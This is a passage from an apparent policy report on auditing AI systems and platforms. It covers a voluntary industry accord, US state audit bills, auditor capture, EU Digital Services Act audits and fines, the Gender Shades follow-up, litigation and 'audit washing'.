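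On this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might audit against. The standards are also internal, and none of the dated commitments sets a common minimum for all six companies. Suppose one company's standard requires testing every model before selling it, and another's requires testing every model before its own staff can use it. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies meet their standards, but only the second standard would have covered a research model like the one behind the July attack.

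The accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, as Desai objected. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report or even name the auditor. The accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Because the accord is voluntary, it has no penalties. If a company falsely announced that it had kept a commitment, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat this as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises, but a company that only missed the deadline would risk little more than embarrassment.

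The promised board committee could be more useful than it looks, because directors can demand documents, delay a release and dismiss executives, none of which an outside auditor can do. If the auditor reported directly to independent directors, managers would find it harder to hide a bad result. The published commitments leave open whether the auditor will report to the committee.

### State laws and bills

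Lawmakers in several US states have considered making outside audits compulsory, but the requirement has often disappeared before a bill became law.

| Measure | Outside audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report published | Vetoed |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Every year from 2030 in a draft; removed from the final text | In force since January 2026 |
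| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Every year in an early version; removed before the legislature passed it | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Michigan, House Bill 4668 (2025) | Every year for large developers | Proposed |
| Illinois AI safety law | Required | Enacted |

California's SB 1047 came closest to a complete audit system. It would have required companies to give auditors access to unredacted documents, and auditors to describe any breach of the law and assess the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted copy of the report and given the full one to the state's attorney general on request. The bill would also have barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting the facts. But the company would have chosen and paid its own auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest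 and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also partly addresses internal use by requiring developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use themselves.

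A company's published framework gives auditors ready-made criteria, since it states what the company will do and the law obliges the company to do it. If a framework says that a safety committee must approve each release, an auditor can ask for the dated approvals. Without an audit, the attorney general must rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and whatever the company discloses. New York's RAISE Act also doesn't require audits, although it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and that office might develop the expertise to check their claims.

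Illinois has made an audit compulsory. It will probably be the first test of whether a legal requirement helps build a profession of good auditors or just leads companies to look for cheap ones.

Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, offered companies a reward instead. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers that met their standards, and certification would have given a developer some protection in court if its model injured someone. That protection would attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If a certifier wrongly approved a developer, people injured by its model would have a harder time winning compensation.

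At the federal level, Germer objected to the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that auditors might lack reliable records. Brundage and colleagues expect tamper-evident records only at the higher assurance levels, but a simpler duty to keep logs of training, testing and release decisions would help auditors at every level. Lawmakers could impose this duty before anyone has settled how to audit the logs.

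### The argument over compulsory audits

Opponents of a legal duty can argue from the proposal's own timetable that, if only AAL-1 is feasible, a compulsory audit would mostly repeat what companies say about themselves and give it official endorsement. Customers might then trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Audit methods also change quickly, and a law that named particular tests could keep auditors running them long after developers had learned to pass them. New York City's bias audits show that legally required tests can go wrong even when the calculation is as simple as the impact ratio.

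Supporters reply that waiting is also risky. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States required approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders, by contrast, supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without them. Auditing methods are also unlikely to mature if companies can refuse to be audited. A legislature could require what auditors can already do, such as testing the strongest models and checking whether a company followed its own release procedure, and let a regulator raise the standard later. This answers the objection only if auditors must state clearly how much their conclusions depend on unverified claims from the company.

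The risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine, is greater here than in most industries because there are so few clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large companies. An auditor of frontier developers might have only six potential clients, and losing one could put it out of business. A law requiring audits would make this worse if it let companies choose their auditors, because it would guarantee steady income to the firms they liked best.

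Voluntary scrutiny does not prevent capture. METR took no fee and still felt pressure to keep OpenAI willing to cooperate. Voluntary testing can also stop, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1. With a legal right of access, an auditor would not need the company's invitation. The best remedy for capture is therefore to give auditors that right, take their appointment and fees out of the company's control, and have a separate body supervise them.

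Governments could do the audits themselves. British and American government institutes have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI. The first reason is hard to dispute, though private auditors will have to recruit from the same small group of people. Spreading the work among private firms does protect against an overbearing government, but it also gives the companies more auditors to play off against one another.

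Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, an AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost about 0.12% of revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2%. Continuous auditing at $5 million a year would cost 1%, which is still small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A law that also covered small developers would need to allow cheaper audits.

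Delay may matter more to companies than fees. A developer that waits three months for an AAL-2 audit before releasing a model could lose customers to a rival that does not. This gives each company a reason to resist audits, but it is also a reason to require them of all developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the burden while the public remains exposed to the others. Auditors could reduce the delay by doing much of the slower work, such as examining security and decision-making, between releases.

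A mandate would also worsen the shortage of experts. Six companies are already looking for auditors in the same month under the accord, and Illinois will add to the demand. If every audit has to cover everything, the available auditors will do them all badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that demand could grow more gradually if insurers offered better terms to audited companies and government buyers refused to buy from the others. A defence ministry that wants to use a model on secret data can insist on a thorough audit without waiting for a law. But its conditions would not bind a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government, however dangerous that developer's internal models might be.

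## What happens after an audit report

An auditor who finds a fault in a chatbot, or in the company behind it, still needs someone else to act on the finding, which can happen in four main ways.

| Route | Who has to act | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, customers, investors or staff | The company keeps the report secret, or has no rivals to lose customers to |
| Contract | A customer whose contract lets it demand repairs | The customer has little bargaining power, or the fault harms other people |
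| Regulator's order | An authority with power over the company | Too few staff, weak evidence, political pressure or a successful appeal |
| Court case | Someone with a right to sue and the money to do it | The evidence is secret, or cannot show that the fault caused the harm |

A contract can require a supplier to act on an audit's findings even if they are never published. For example, a hospital's contract could require the supplier to fix its software within 60 days or refund the fee if the yearly audit finds that the software rates more than 5% of seriously ill patients as non-urgent. But normally only the hospital can enforce this agreement, and it may hesitate if changing suppliers would disrupt its emergency department. An employer has even less reason to press a vendor of hiring software, because faults in that software mainly harm applicants the employer has already turned away.

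### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known case of publicity changing AI products began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament, nearly half of them with darker skin. According to WGBH News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), all three services correctly classified 99% of the light-skinned men but did much worse on darker-skinned women.

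The auditors sent the companies the paper, with company names removed, seven weeks before the results became public. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
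| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The timing suggests the audit had an effect. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so within 190 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The auditors had not given the companies the test photographs, which made it harder to tune the software to the test. Naming several rivals together probably also helped, because a company that did nothing risked looking worse than competitors that had fixed the problem.

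The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had run this test on their services in 2017, so their error rates may also have fallen since then. The auditors did not choose at random which companies to name, and with only five companies, other differences between them could explain the results. The named companies may have been planning updates anyway. The audit probably sped up the improvements, but the follow-up cannot show by how much.

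Repeating the test also provided a check on the companies' claims. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

Public pressure mostly improved what the audit had measured. A 2019 US government study tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM created a new problem when it tried to build a more diverse dataset using photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

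### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

A regulator can order a company to make changes, and can fine it if it refuses. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission has this power over online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026, so OpenAI will also have to commission audits under the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

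Article 37 of the Act requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year, at its own expense. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months. For each duty under the Act, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

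The company then has a month to explain in a second report how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe what it will do instead. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, although it can remove confidential information. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

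Nineteen services published the first round of audits at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined most of the reports and found them unambitious. Under its contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore copied the law's wording into its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any.

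The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY did not mention this as a problem, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what the law required. EY also stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere. This is a large omission, because recommendation algorithms are among the main reasons people worry about these platforms.

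The reports revealed some of the companies' internal rules. For example, Facebook starts to restrict users for "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the restriction lasts 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and a regulator can now challenge the seven-violation threshold.

Auditors also left gaps where the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, reasoning that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that an industry group of audit firms had recommended this approach, and that auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no such exception. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and state that other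 evidence may exist.

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did give opinions on matters under investigation. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. According to Albert, FTI was the only first-round auditor to give a negative opinion on these duties. In one instance, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The following year, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

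The duty to answer an auditor is fairly weak, since X could reject the advice as long as it gave reasons, and then choose a different auditor. Albert acknowledges that regular changes of auditor can protect independence, but here the company chose when to change and who the replacement would be.

The share of negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second, according to Compact's article *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which relies on an analysis by KPMG, one of the auditors. Some platforms may have complied better. But the percentages for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. X could have lowered the negative share just by moving to an auditor that withheld opinions.

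The criteria have become more precise since then. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which most companies used in their 2026 reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Auditors also now check whether companies that signed the EU's voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation keep to them. However, stricter auditing does not guarantee a change in conduct. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

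### Where the Commission gets its evidence

The Commission has issued large fines, but as far as the published accounts show, it based them mostly on its own inquiries. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and for failures in advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for basing its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The investigators used information from customs authorities and the results of mystery shopping, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under DSA*. Temu had not published an audit report when the other platforms released theirs in late 2025.

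In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to deal with unsafe and counterfeit goods. AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on its duty to assess and reduce such risks. The company called the fine disproportionate and was considering its options, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026).

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists the evidence as public sources, internal responses, Meta's answers to questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The list does not mention audits.

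The audits may still have helped behind the scenes. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent a year studying the first round of audits and risk assessments to identify common risks. But the mystery shoppers tested what users encounter, which produced a kind of evidence that the first audits mostly lacked.

After a fine, a company must still fix the problems. Temu had three months to submit an action plan, after which a board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported the plan's approval on 26 October, five months after the fine. If Temu does not carry out the plan,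 the Commission can impose further penalties that accumulate over time.

Companies can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. Meta has promised to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge its moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EY's first audit of Facebook had skipped several of the provisions on these subjects.

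Politics can also slow enforcement. Albert expects the Commission to be cautious in enforcing the systemic-risk duties because they are complex and the US government is hostile to penalties on American companies. An auditor's negative opinion could make a delay harder to justify, but only if the auditor is willing to give one.

### Audits in court

An audit can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a woman sues an employer whose software rejected her. An audit covering thousands of applicants and showing an impact ratio of 0.6 for women would support her claim that the software disadvantages women. The employer might respond with a study showing that the software's scores predict how well people do the job. A favourable audit of an earlier version, or of another employer's applicants, would help the employer much less.

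Some companies avoid audits so that they can plead ignorance of problems, but a British case shows that failing to check for them can also be a legal risk, at least for public bodies. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in Cardiff. The software's supplier would not disclose the training data because it considered the data commercially confidential. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had broken its legal duty to consider equality because it had never checked the software for racial or sex bias, either directly or through independent verification. The court did not have to decide whether the software was biased.

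That duty covers public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so an ordinary private employer could not lose a case on the same ground. But a police force that has to check its software may refuse to buy from a supplier that will not allow an audit.

Companies can also try to keep an audit secret by having a lawyer commission it. In the United States and many other countries, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so an opponent cannot normally demand to see them. The argument for applying privilege to audits is that a company will look harder for bias if it does not have to hand the results to people who might sue it, but outsiders get no assurance from a report they cannot read.

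An American court may refuse to treat the audit report as privileged if the company would have ordered the same report for ordinary business reasons. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the rejected applicant could still ask for the selection data and have her own expert calculate the ratio. If the company quotes the favourable parts of the audit in its defence, it may have to disclose the rest.

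A company that publishes a false claim about an audit may break EU consumer law, which forbids traders to claim falsely that they have signed a code of conduct or that an organisation has approved their product. A company can also break the law by violating a code it says it follows, if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the violation could affect a consumer's decision. A promise to have an independent auditor test a chatbot every year would be firm and verifiable.

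American law on deceptive claims works similarly. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of advertising "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence. The company accepted an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable testing. The commission did not have to prove that the software had harmed anyone.

### What a harmed person can get

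None of these routes reliably compensates the people a system has harmed. Publicity led companies to improve their face analysis software, but did nothing for people the software had already misclassified. A customer that enforces a contract gets its own money back. Fines that the Commission imposes on platforms go to the EU's budget.

The Digital Services Act says that users can seek compensation, under EU and national law, for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties. But Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaking the Act while the Commission is responsible for enforcing it. Even if they can, a pensioner who lost €5,000 to an investment scam advertised on Facebook would probably have to show that better checks would have stopped that particular advertisement. A final decision against Meta would help to show that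 its checks were inadequate, but not that they caused the pensioner's loss.

Audits of bias create a similar difficulty because they measure groups. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men for interviews but only 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Without the bias, ten more women would have been interviewed, but the audit cannot show which ten of the 60 rejected women they were. Each rejected woman has about a one in six chance of being among them, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts commonly require.

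A group claim can partly solve this problem. A court could divide compensation among all 60 women, or order the employer to reconsider them. EU law also lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the Digital Services Act. These cases still take money and time. The women with defective PIP breast implants won provisional payments from the company that had certified the manufacturer, but more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

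For many people, the quickest remedy is a new decision. Under the Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has removed can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an approved outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The user doesn't need an audit to do this, but an auditor can help by checking whether the complaints system works, for example by submitting complaints with known correct answers and counting how many the platform gets right.

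### The charge of audit washing

Critics of auditing say that a company can use a weak or narrow audit to make a bad system look acceptable and to put off stricter rules. They call this "audit washing", after Metzinger's "ethics washing". HireVue's press release about its hiring software and the invented test data in New York both fit this description. So does a platform's positive audit if the auditor gives no assurance on the algorithms that decide what people see.

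A narrow audit can legitimise a system even if every number in it is correct. *Gender Shades* tested whether face analysis was equally accurate for everyone. Someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds at all may see a more accurate system as a greater threat, because it is better at tracking people. Raji and Buolamwini warned that reducing differences in error rates would not by itself prevent misuse. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition business and Amazon paused sales to the police. Neither decision followed from an accuracy score, but campaigners and politicians had cited the audit for years in calling for limits on police use.

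The charge does not apply to all audits. The companies audited in *Gender Shades* fixed much of the fault that the audit had measured, and in Gujarat pollution fell after researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. In both cases, the companies did not choose the auditor, and someone outside could impose consequences on them for a bad result. In New York, where employers choose their auditors and the city has seldom enforced the law, there is little sign that the audits have changed how employers hire.

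Audit washing does the most damage when a favourable report stops someone from acting. There is little sign of this at the European Commission, which has pursued large platforms whatever their auditors concluded. Customers are easier to mislead because they seldom read the full report. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring any company that advertises an audit to state, just as prominently, what the auditor did not examine. For example, a platform announcing a positive opinion would have to disclose if its auditor had not checked how its recommendation algorithm works.
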